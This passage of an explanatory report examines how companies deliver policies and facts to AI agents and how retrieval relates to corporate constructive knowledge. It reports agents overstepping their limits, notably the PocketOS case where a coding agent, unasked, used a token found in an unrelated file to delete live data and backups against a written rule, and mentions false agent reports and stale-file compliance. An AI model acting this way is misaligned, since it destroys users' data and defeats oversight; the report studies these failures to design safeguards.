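In 94.5% of 6,743 violations, the model's answer mentioned the regulation it broke, often while explaining why the company might prefer the cheaper supplier. More information would not have prevented those violations. The study covers only one kind of purchase and mostly models with downloadable weights, so stronger models may behave differently. Even so, companies should word a preservation order as "do not delete these mailboxes" rather than "the legal department has issued an order concerning these mailboxes", since this is easy to do.

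### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. PocketOS's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account soon afterward (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Each company has an interest in stressing the other's mistakes, but their accounts agree on the main events.

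The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. According to Crane, a single command then removed the live data and its backups in nine seconds.

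The agent did not know that the volume held live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, as the false reports in the handbook tests suggest. But the agent could have found out by reading Railway's documentation or asking Crane, so this was not a policy-invisible violation, in which a user requests the action and nothing the agent has seen is relevant to the policy.

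PocketOS's agent also quoted a written rule it had been given, never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule did not literally cover a storage volume, though its purpose clearly did.

When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. That safeguard was missing when a program sent the same command directly, and Railway erased the volume at once without asking for confirmation. A token with narrower powers would also have helped. Crane says Railway did not offer one, while Abdelwahab says it did but had not made the choice obvious.

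Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. An agent could still make the same wrong guess, but the customer would now have two days to undo it.

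## How are an organization's facts and rules delivered to an agent?

Models usually follow a constraint that appears in the task itself, so the pump manufacturer needed to put its preservation order in the agent's context window before the agent deleted anything. To do this, a company can write the rule into standing instructions, let the agent search for it, or attach it to the data it protects. It can also have a program check each action or have a person approve it. These methods fail in different ways, and a company can combine them.

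### Standing instructions and context files

The simplest method is to put the rule in a document that the agent's software loads at the start of every task. Programmers do this with context files, plain text files that describe a software project, its conventions and its test commands. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads a file called CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex CLI loads one called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file.

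*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, October 2026) describes how the two products deliver these files. Both put the file in a message that the model receives before the user's request. Claude Code adds a preamble requiring the model to follow the instructions "exactly as written". Anything the model looks up, including the project's code, arrives separately as tool output. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output because otherwise a stranger could take over an agent by hiding commands in a web page.

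Context files do little to help agents write working code. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents on 438 programming tasks. The files made no significant difference to how many tasks the agents solved, and they raised costs by about a fifth. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions over 288 runs: no file, a file always in context, and reference pages that the agent could open. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks with no file and 55.6% with either the file or the reference pages, while Codex did slightly worse with help than without. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents lacked skill, not information. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

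Whether the code works is a poor measure of whether an agent obeys a rule, since a prohibition does not help the agent finish the task. But Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents generally followed the instructions in the files. For example, agents used the package installer uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not.

Agents rarely look for rules that their software has not loaded. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four models on 106 problem reports from 49 open-source projects. Some projects ban code written by AI, and others require contributors to disclose it. When the software did not load the relevant rule automatically, the agents opened the document containing it in 12 of 347 runs.

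Yang and colleagues then copied the rule into the file that the software loads. Three of the four models disclosed their involvement more often, in 60% to 77% of runs. Copying a ban had almost no effect. GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs, and the other models never declined. Obeying the ban would have meant abandoning the task, whereas the pump manufacturer's agent only had to leave out two of forty mailboxes to obey the preservation order.

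### When standing instructions go out of date

Xu and Wu built 40 small software projects, each with an outdated context file that conflicted with the existing code. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. When the agents chose between the file's conventions and the code's, they followed the outdated file 90.1% of the time. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

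The researchers added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving the existing code precedence. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence could do harm if the file contained a new rule that the code did not follow yet, but they did not test that case.

Outdated files are common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since someone added them. For 24 days, an instruction file in OpenAI's own Codex CLI repository included a request for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

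Even a current rule can lose its effect during a long task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that compliance tended to fall as an agent wrote more code in a session, although varying the length of the configuration file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether a model acts on something mentioned early in a conversation when it becomes relevant later. In one group of tests, GPT-4.1 did so in 57.4% of short conversations and 31.5% of much longer ones. When the user had also asked for a warning, it did so in 100% and 80.6%. A company should therefore write "warn me before deleting these mailboxes" and not just mention that a lawsuit is likely.

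The IT agent's instructions could easily include a general ban on deleting mailboxes under a preservation order, but they might not have room for a list of every order, contract restriction and confidentiality agreement. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a commercial platform that by default limits the business definitions it gives an agent to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Someone would also have to remove each order from the list when the legal department lifted it.

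Some agents keep their own notes. Claude Code maintains notes on each project for later sessions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes these notes as part of one user's private configuration, so a rule that one employee's agent has learned may not reach a colleague's agent. Research cited in *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) also found that software that keeps only the most useful memories tends to discard constraints. Such software may drop a rule that matters once a year because the rule goes unused the rest of the time.

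### How retrieval works

Retrieval saves space in the context window by searching for documents when a task seems to need them. A typical system works as follows:

1. Software splits the organization's documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model, trained to represent meaning as numbers, turns each passage into a vector. This is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
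3. The same model turns the query into a vector. The query may be the user's request or a search phrase written by the agent.
4. The system scores each passage by its similarity to the query. If every vector has length one, the score is usually the sum of *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … over all the numbers in the query vector *q* and the passage vector *p*. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
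5. The system puts the few highest-scoring passages in the agent's context window. The agent never receives the others.

Other systems rank passages by the words they share with the query. BM25, a widely used formula, gives more weight to rare words. *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (2026) describes a system in which a slower model then reads the query together with each top-ranked passage and improves their order. This step cannot add passages that the first search missed.

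A search also covers only the systems the company has connected to it. Claude users, for example, can add connectors, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* defines as integrations with a claude.ai account. If the pump manufacturer connected its shared drive but not the legal department's case-management system, no search would find the order.

### Why a rule is harder to find than an answer

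Suppose the search does cover the legal department's system, and the agent enters "clear old mailboxes of former employees". The best matches will probably be the retention policy, a guide to archiving mail and a notice about storage costs, all of which permit the deletion. The preservation order forbids it but resembles the request much less, because it mentions none of these subjects. It names a customer, a batch of pumps and five "custodians" who must "retain all correspondence".

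An employee who searched for "Which engineers are under a legal hold?" would probably find the hold order at once, because the question and the order share a subject. A company that tested its search with questions like this would conclude that the search worked.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 125 tasks about personal facts. In one example, a user mentions owning a cat and much later asks whether lilies would make a good centerpiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but the question does not mention animals, so a similarity search is unlikely to return the earlier message.

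When asked for a fact directly, the best of six memory systems always recalled it. When the request only implied that a fact mattered, none of the six answered more than 14.4% of requests correctly, and a simpler retrieval system reached 16.0%. The same model answered 84.0% of these requests correctly when the researchers put the fact in its context window. The model usually had the knowledge needed to connect the fact to the request, but it could use that knowledge only after the search had selected the fact.

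Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact too obviously resembled the request, and none of the tasks concerned company policy. The 16.0% therefore doesn't estimate how often retrieval finds constraints in general. *Memory That Looks Forward* reports that a retrieval system reached 51.62% on *TriggerBench*, where the constraints also share little wording with the situations that make them relevant. The 84.0% and 16.0% can still be compared with each other, because the tasks and the model were the same.

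More searching did not solve the problem. One system in Li and colleagues' test could take up to fifteen search steps but scored at most 7.2%. To learn about the user's cat, it would have had to guess that the user might own one and search for that. Keeping a 200-line file of facts about the user always in context brought the score to 68.8%. A file that short may hold the important facts about one person, but not the important facts about a company.

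A preservation order is easier for an agent to guess than a cat, because a language model's training covers the rule that companies facing lawsuits must keep evidence. The pump manufacturer could therefore require its agent to search for "legal hold" and for each owner's name before deleting a mailbox. Forty searches by name would take little time. *PolicyBank* (2026) similarly instructs an agent to call a policy lookup tool before it helps with any new request. But a company can require such searches only for the kinds of rule it has thought of in advance.

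### A mathematical limit on vector search

Vector search also has a limit that better wording cannot remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of a fixed length cannot return every possible combination of documents. Suppose there are *n* documents, and every set of *k* documents should be the top result for some query. Suppose also that each document in the set must outscore every other document by at least 2*γ*. If *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of such sets, then the number of dimensions *d*, meaning the length of each vector, must satisfy

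*d* ≥ log *C*(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/*γ*).

The proof is geometric. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required margin forces any two of them to be at least 2*γ* apart. Balls of radius *γ* around these vectors therefore do not overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + *γ*. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most (1 + 1/*γ*)^*d* small ones.

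With a million documents and *γ* = 0.1, embeddings need at least 52 dimensions to return any set of ten documents, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings researchers use have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web search systems use fewer than 1,000.

Real embedding models do much worse than this bound allows. Weller and colleagues built a dataset, LIMIT, of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?" Each question has two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct answers among their top 100 results. BM25 came close to a perfect score because the questions and descriptions used the same words. When synonyms were substituted in a version with 46 descriptions, BM25's score fell by about 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it received the original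 46 descriptions at once, but no model can read all of a large company's files for every task.

The theorem matters most when a task depends on an unusual combination of documents, such as every lawsuit, contract and privacy request that affects forty mailboxes. It doesn't explain why a search would miss one preservation order, since by this bound, returning any two documents out of a million requires only 12 dimensions. The obstacle in that case is wording, and BM25's results suggest searching for the engineers' exact names, which the order must contain, instead of text with a similar meaning.

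### What happens after the search

An agent can have the right documents and still get the task wrong. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulated a bank whose agents had to find its rules among 698 documents while talking to customers. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The best system completed 25.5% of tasks. When agents were given exactly the documents each task required, the best result was 39.7%. The tasks were hard, requiring 18.6 documents on average, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

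Better retrieval can make errors more convincing. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) adapted a search system to a collection of 947 AI policy documents. The adapted system found relevant passages more often, but its answers did not consistently improve. When the collection lacked the relevant document, the system sometimes gave false answers more confidently. An agent that finds a clear retention policy and no preservation order might likewise become more confident that it can delete records.

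Whether a rule applies can also depend on who issued it and whether a later decision replaced it. *ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for organizations in which these facts are spread across many users' messages. The system breaks a task into steps, works out which steps depend on others and carries them out in an order that respects those dependencies. It can search by similarity, filter records by details such as author, role or topic, and follow links from a message to replies and later decisions. At the pump manufacturer, a filter could limit the search to notices from the general counsel, and a link could lead from the order to a later notice lifting it.

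Org-Agent correctly answered 44.03% of 745 questions about group conversations, compared with 37.72% for BM25 and 38.79% for the best competing memory system. Without the filters, links and organized notes, its score fell to 40.40%. It did better than BM25 on questions about revised facts and decisions (28.97% against 15.89%), but worse at recognizing when the conversations did not contain an answer. An agent must be able to recognize this before it concludes that no preservation order exists. Every system used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the differences between them are more informative than the scores.

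Zhuang and colleagues also tested how the system handled requests from users with different levels of authority. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 72.39% with the system and 64.12% without it. Qwen3-32B also scored higher on average with the system, but disclosed protected information more often.

### Labels attached to the data

With a label, the agent doesn't need to search for a restriction. If the mail system labels two mailboxes "legal hold" and the listing tool returns the label, the agent receives the restriction along with the mailbox names, however the IT manager worded the request. Someone still has to apply the label, keep it current and make sure the tool returns it.

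*Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this for computer security. Its authors work at Sola Security, which develops the system. In their example, two companies each have a storage folder that appears to be readable by anyone on the internet. One holds images for a public website. The other holds payment records, but a manager has formally accepted the risk and no public route reaches the folder. The technical settings are identical, and only the companies' documents explain the difference.

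Their software reads policies, audit reports and other documents and breaks them into single statements, which they call claims. It records each claim's source, date and authority and attaches the claim to the computer resource it concerns. If a document contradicts another document or the live system, the software keeps both versions and shows the agent the conflict. A claim becomes dormant when all its sources have expired.

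Yavin and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one company's live systems in 78 tasks.

| What the agent had to judge | Tasks | Score | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a problem in a security report still exist? | 30 | 0.97 | The report was out of date every time |
| Does a resource comply with a policy clause? | 32 | 0.83 | Half complied and half did not |
| Does a resource match the architecture document? | 16 | 0.86 | It matched every time |

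The 0.97 is the share of tasks in which the agent pointed out that the report and the live system disagreed. An agent that always claimed a disagreement would have scored 1.0, so the researchers also checked whether the agent had found the contradicting evidence, and it usually had. The 0.83 is more informative because the correct answer varied, although it includes half marks for a correct verdict based on the wrong document.

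Yavin and colleagues did not run the same agent with ordinary document search, or without the documents, so the scores do not show how much the attached claims helped. In the company's earlier test on 28 cloud investigations, its map of technical systems scored 0.549 for coverage, while two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored 0.340 and 0.281. That test did not isolate the value of claims from documents either.

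The software found 80% of the 1,355 claims that a group of AI models had identified in six documents. Only 0.5% of the claims it extracted had no support in their source. For a preservation order, the claims it missed would be the more serious problem, because a mailbox without a label looks safe to delete, while an unnecessary label just uses some storage.

A label also reaches the model as tool output, which ranks below standing instructions. The retention policy in the IT agent's instructions allowed deletion after twelve months. Xu and Wu's results suggest that an agent might notice a conflicting label, mention it in its report and delete the mailbox anyway. Their experiment concerned coding conventions, and agents may well treat a legal label more cautiously. The company could avoid the conflict by stating in the policy that a legal hold always takes precedence.

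### A check at the moment of action

A program outside the model can enforce a rule by intercepting commands before they take effect, as Wu and Gong's Sentinel does. The rule then works even if the model no longer has it or never received it. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* compares two similar coding systems. One enforced its limits in software, and its agents never exceeded them. The other stated its limits only in the model's instructions, and one agent ran for 67 rounds when the limit was 30.

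Someone has to turn the written policy into a test that a program can run. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a language model to do this. For each tool that changes a database, the model turns the policy into yes-or-no questions and combines them into a logical rule. It also writes code that examines earlier tool results for definite violations. For the pump manufacturer, the rule might be:

*allow deletion = (the owner left more than twelve months ago) and not (the owner is under a preservation order)*.

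The program can check the first part using the mailbox list. For the second, it needs the legal department's current list of orders, which the company would have to deliver to one program instead of every agent. If the list is unavailable, the program should block the deletion, because treating "unknown" as "no" would repeat the original mistake.

Simpler controls are already in use. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code lets users set rules that allow a command, deny it or require the agent to ask first, and it checks deny rules before the others. A deny rule could block every mailbox deletion, but blocking the deletion of only two mailboxes would require the legal department's list.

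Tuan and Sanyal argue that companies control what goes into their agents much more carefully than what comes out. Their platform filtered the information and tools available to an agent and required approval for sensitive operations. As of May 2026, it did not yet check the agent's output against the definitions it had given the agent.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes that before an action takes effect, a system should establish who authorized it, which policy applies and whether the evidence is current. For example, an agent could prepare a $75,000 payment, but the software would not send it until the required approval arrived. The system would also keep a record of the check, which would let the pump manufacturer see later which version of the legal department's list the program had used. The paper includes no test data.

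### Asking a person

Some facts are not in any system the agent can reach, so it has to ask for them. However, a request for approval does not guarantee careful review. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a finding that users of coding agents approve 93% of the requests they receive. Most of those actions may have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily stop reading the requests. Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of requests by having another model review actions in the user's place. Such reviewers still sometimes miss when an agent goes further than it should.

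Companies also can't rely on agents to decide when a person should take over. Some of the projects in Yang and colleagues' test required a human to carry out a critical step. Without a reminder, no agent left that step to a person in any of 37 runs. After the researchers pointed out the violation, one of the four models left the step to a person in three of nine runs, and the others never did. It is safer for the software to refer the decision to a person automatically whenever an agent tries to do something irreversible.

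The question must also go to someone who knows the answer. Instead of asking the IT manager, the software could have sent the forty names to the legal department and asked whether the company had to keep any of those people's email.

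## Is a fact that retrieval could have found a fact the organization had notice of?

The pump manufacturer's general counsel knew about the preservation order, so the company counts as knowing about it no matter how badly its AI agent searched. The quality of a search matters more when nobody in the company knows the fact, as when the customer's letter threatening to sue sat unread in a general service mailbox. Suppose an AI agent could have searched that mailbox for threats of legal action and found the letter in five seconds, but nobody ran the search.

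A lawyer would ask whether a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the letter, while an engineer would ask how often the search finds what it should. A fast, accurate search doesn't settle the lawyer's question, because a company can have an excellent search tool and no reason to run a particular search. Courts have also accepted that a search can be reasonable even if it misses a quarter of the relevant documents, which is far too many for an agent that acts on the results all day.

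### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure a company's knowledge of a fact by how quickly and reliably the company can establish it. The proposal builds on the theory of the extended mind, which Diamantis had already applied to companies. Perrier gives each procedure for finding out the fact a score between 0 and 1. For a system that searches documents and has a language model read the results, the score is

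score = 1/(1 + *T*/*τ*) × *r* × (1 − *g*) × (1 − *v*).

The first factor measures speed. *T* is the average time the procedure takes, and *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. An instant procedure scores 1 for speed, and one that takes the reference time scores one half. The other factors give the chance that nothing goes wrong. Recall, *r*, is the chance that the search finds the letter, *g* is the chance that the model misstates its contents, and *v* is the chance that a final check reaches the wrong conclusion.

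In an invented example, the search takes five seconds against a reference time of 60 seconds, with recall of 0.90, a generation error of 0.02 and a verification error of 0.05. The speed factor is 1/(1 + 5/60), or 0.92. The chance of no error is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.84. The score is the product of these two numbers, about 0.77.

The company's overall score for the fact is the best score among all the procedures available to it. Perrier then connects the scores to legal standards:

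- **Actual knowledge.** The company ran a procedure whose score passes a high threshold, even on a cautious estimate of its errors.
- **Constructive knowledge.** The company had a procedure available that passes the threshold for constructive knowledge, whether or not anyone used it.
- **Wilful blindness.** The company was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided a cheap, nearly certain way to confirm it.
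- **Recklessness.** The company relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that it was unreliable.

Perrier does not propose values for these thresholds, but uses 0.7 in a simulation. By that standard, the pump manufacturer had constructive knowledge of the threat, because 0.77 is above 0.7. If the agent had run the search, the company might have had actual knowledge even if no employee ever saw the result. That would depart from *Sulyma*, where the Supreme Court held that actual knowledge requires a person to be aware of the information.

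Perrier also suggests scoring the whole company by the share of legally important facts it could establish, weighted by importance. A low score could be evidence that the company negligently failed to build adequate systems, or that its directors neglected their duty to stay informed.

### Who sets the reference time?

The result depends heavily on the reference time, which the formula does not specify. The table compares the five-second search with a clerk who reads the customer's correspondence in ten minutes and gets the right answer 99% of the time.

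| Reference time | Five-second search | Ten-minute check by a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 60 seconds | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 1 hour | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 1 day | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the company "knows" about the letter through its search tool if the reference time is longer than about 25 seconds. Changing the reference time can change this result even if the company and its software stay the same. Whoever chooses the reference time is therefore deciding how much effort the law may require, which a court would have to decide without the formula.

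A reference time of one minute also gives the clerk's careful check a score of only 0.09, although ten minutes is very little effort to spend before permanently deleting evidence. Buyers of land are deemed to know what a title search would have shown, even though the search can take hours. A reference time of a day would suit those cases better, but then nearly every computer search would get the full score for speed, and the score would measure only reliability.

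Perrier's simulation has the same difficulty. It compares two imaginary companies that each hold 62 documents, some of which use euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. LegacyCorp searches by keyword, while ModernCorp searches by meaning and has GPT-4 read the results. The keyword search failed on two of the four questions. On the other two, it found everything it needed in about six seconds but scored 0.62 and 0.63. ModernCorp took about two seconds and scored 0.83. These figures imply a reference time of about ten seconds. Because the threshold for knowledge was 0.7, the simulation treated LegacyCorp as not knowing facts that it had established without error in six seconds.

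Perrier calls this a toy model. The search times were simulated, so the results illustrate the formula and are not evidence that it matches what courts would decide.

### Independent errors, known recall and hindsight

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the errors are independent. Perrier acknowledges this and recommends measuring the combined error directly if they are not. For a single search with small error rates, dependence makes little difference. In the worked example, the chance of no error is between 0.83, if the errors never coincide, and 0.90, if they coincide as much as possible, so the score would be between 0.77 and 0.83.

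The formula also needs a figure for recall, which a company can only estimate by testing. Perrier uses a standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, to allow for small tests. If a search fails on a share *e* of *n* random test questions, there is at least 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than

*e* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

If the pump manufacturer's search fails on 10 of 100 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Using that figure for retrieval alone lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.67, below the threshold. If the search failed at the same rate on 1,000 questions, the score would be 0.74. A company could therefore reduce what it demonstrably knows by testing its search less. Perrier answers that using an untested system for important decisions may itself be reckless.

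A larger test does not help if its questions differ from the ones people ask. The memory systems that Li and colleagues tested did far worse when a request only implied that a fact mattered than when it asked for the fact directly. The pump manufacturer's retrieval system might have a recall of 0.90 for "Has any customer threatened to sue?" and close to zero for "clear old mailboxes".

So it matters which search a court considers. Perrier's test for constructive knowledge uses the best procedure available rather than the one the company ran. Once the letter has been found, the customer's lawyers know what it says and can easily write a query that finds it. Almost any fact in a searchable file would look easy to discover that way. The highway department's employee in *Bindas*, who already knew that the missing plan existed, had the same advantage.

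A fairer test would run the queries a careful person in the same job would have tried at the time, on the system as it then was. The patent court took a similar approach to the student's webpage in *Blue Calypso*.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

People who search can also badly misjudge what share of the relevant documents they have found. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's search software on almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they were satisfied that they had at least 75% of the relevant documents.

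For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, average recall (the share of relevant documents found) was 20%, with a range of 2.8% to 78.7%. To estimate what the searches had missed, they took random samples from parts of the database that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged the documents without knowing which came from the samples. The estimate left out any relevant documents elsewhere in the database, so true recall may have been lower.

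The lawyers were misled because most of what they saw was useful. Precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, averaged 79%. A searcher can judge precision by reading the results, but judging recall also requires knowing about the relevant documents the search missed.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but employees involved in it tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One letter called it "the subject of your last letter". A device known as "trap correction" appeared elsewhere as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing its names and stopped only because they ran out of time. Salton (1986) noted that the software could search for synonyms,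 but users had to supply them.

Adding words to narrow a search made it more likely to miss relevant documents. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the searcher thinks of one word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it, while the figures for another word are 50% and 60%. The chance that a search requiring both words finds a given relevant document is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%.

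Searching by meaning handles synonyms much better, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for current systems. But an AI agent that receives ten relevant passages is in the same position as the lawyers, because it cannot tell from those passages whether an eleventh exists.

### How complete must a search be in a lawsuit?

American courts have had to decide how many missed documents are acceptable when one side in a lawsuit must search its files for the other. By 2012 some lawyers were using software for these searches. Senior lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program predicts how they would mark the rest.

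*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, was apparently the first decision to approve this method. Five women had sued an advertising group for sex discrimination, and the search covered more than three million emails. The women objected that the group's lawyers could not certify the results as complete. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck replied that no lawyer could honestly certify that in a case of that size, whatever the search method, and that the rules require a search proportionate to the case, not a complete or perfect one. He cited Blair and Maron against relying on keywords, and other research in which human reviewers agreed with each other only about 70% to 75% of the time.

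But Peck rejected the company's proposal to stop after reviewing and handing over the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at a cost of about $200,000. He called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew what the documents below the cutoff contained. After training the software, the company had to check a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected. Peck thought one highly important document in the sample might be reason to retrain the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

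A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case against chicken producers in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, gave a figure for adequate recall. It required a lawyer who knew the case to review 3,000 documents without knowing how they had been classified. The sample consisted of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review.

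Suppose the reviewers marked 100,000 documents as relevant and a sample shows that 90% of them are, so they found about 90,000 relevant documents. If they rejected 50,000 and 10% of a sample of those is relevant, they missed about 5,000. If the software excluded 900,000 and 2.5% of a sample of those is relevant, it missed about 22,500 more. Estimated recall is 90,000 divided by the total of all three, 117,500, or about 77%.

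According to the order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. But a review with higher recall can still be inadequate, and one with somewhat lower recall can be adequate, because the number and nature of the missed documents also matter.

The order measures recall only within the documents the parties have already collected, and assumes that the collection is adequate. If the pump manufacturer's collection left out the service mailbox, the unread letter would not reduce its recall. These rulings also decide how thoroughly a party must search, not whether it knew what was in the documents it missed.

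### Why 90% is too low for an agent

Missing a quarter of the relevant emails may do little harm in a lawsuit, because several emails often prove the same point. If four emails mention a threat to sue and a search has a 75% chance of finding each, the chance of missing all four is about 0.4% (0.25⁴), assuming the misses are independent. They would not be independent if all four emails used the same euphemism. But a prohibition may appear in only one document, such as an order to preserve a mailbox, and a search with 75% recall will miss that order one time in four.

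The chance of missing a restriction grows with the number of actions. Suppose an AI agent takes 20 actions, each subject to a different restriction, and searches for the restriction each time with a recall of 0.90. If the results are independent, the chance that it misses nothing is 0.90 to the 20th power, or about 12%. To have a 95% chance of missing nothing, it would need a recall of about 0.997. The agent can also make a mistake after finding a restriction. With the worked example's 84% chance of no error per action, it would get all 20 right about 3% of the time.

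Most actions have no restriction to find, so these 20 might be scattered among 1,000 routine ones. The agent would miss two of them on average. If the misses had a common cause, they would cluster. In the extreme case, the search would find all 20 restrictions nine times out of ten and miss all 20 the tenth time. The average would still be two misses, but a company could use the system for months without noticing a problem.

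A lawyer's incomplete search can also be corrected later, because the other side can challenge it and the judge can order another search. An agent that has permanently deleted a mailbox cannot repair the damage by searching again. A search tool can therefore be good enough to satisfy a court in a document dispute but not safe enough to rely on when deciding what an agent may delete.

### Does cheaper search expand what a company is deemed to know?

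Courts have long considered how difficult a search would have been, so it would be odd for them to ignore how much easier searching has become. Perrier argues that a board that could have found a fact in milliseconds has a weaker excuse than one that would have needed archivists to work for months. If courts ignored this difference, a company could profit from searching its records instantly and still plead that nobody had looked.

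German scholars have made a similar argument about the duty to organize knowledge. Linke reports Spindler and Seidel's view that the effort a company can be excused from making is shrinking "asymptotically" toward zero as data becomes easier to store and search. In their view, easier search makes it harder for a company to excuse a failure to look something up, but a fact does not count as known merely because it is available in a database.

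Judges have worried about how far such reasoning would extend. In the SAIC case, Tatel objected to pooling what all the employees knew, and a pool of everything a computer could find would be far larger. The German limit on superhuman knowledge reflects a similar concern.

Employers often hold electronic records that would reveal unpaid overtime, so American overtime disputes are a good test of this question. Under federal law, an employer owes overtime only if it knew or should have known about the extra work. In the Eighth Circuit's *Hertz v. Woodbury County* (2009), employees of an Iowa sheriff's department argued that the county should have known about their overtime from its dispatch system, which logged when officers went on and off duty. The court rejected this argument, holding that access to records does not necessarily amount to constructive knowledge, because the standard is what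 the employer "should have known", not what it could have known.

The court gave two main reasons. Checking the logs of about forty employees every day would have been a severe burden, and the sheriff testified that the county would have had to hire more staff. The department also had an established procedure for claiming overtime, which the officers regularly used. Software can now compare logs with timesheets in seconds, which undermines the argument about burden but not the one about the procedure, because an employer can reasonably expect people to report their own hours. The procedure argument does not extend to a customer who has already sent a letter, since that customer has no further step to take.

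The Eighth Circuit left open that access to records might be enough in another case. The US Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2020-5* (2020), guidance on people who work from home, went a little further. It said employers generally need not sort through records of when employees used their work devices, but a footnote adds that if consulting such records is practical in the circumstances, they "would form the basis of constructive knowledge". As AI makes more records practical to consult, that footnote could matter more than the general rule. However, the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Constructive Knowledge Off The Clock Claim Rejected* describes a Fifth Circuit decision that "mere 'access'" to computer-usage reports was not enough to show constructive knowledge.

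### Systems a company never built

If a court counts only the searches a company can already run, buying better search software can increase the company's legal exposure. In Perrier's model, improving the search tools never lowers the score, so a company with poor tools is deemed to know less than a competitor with good ones, which would reward carelessness.

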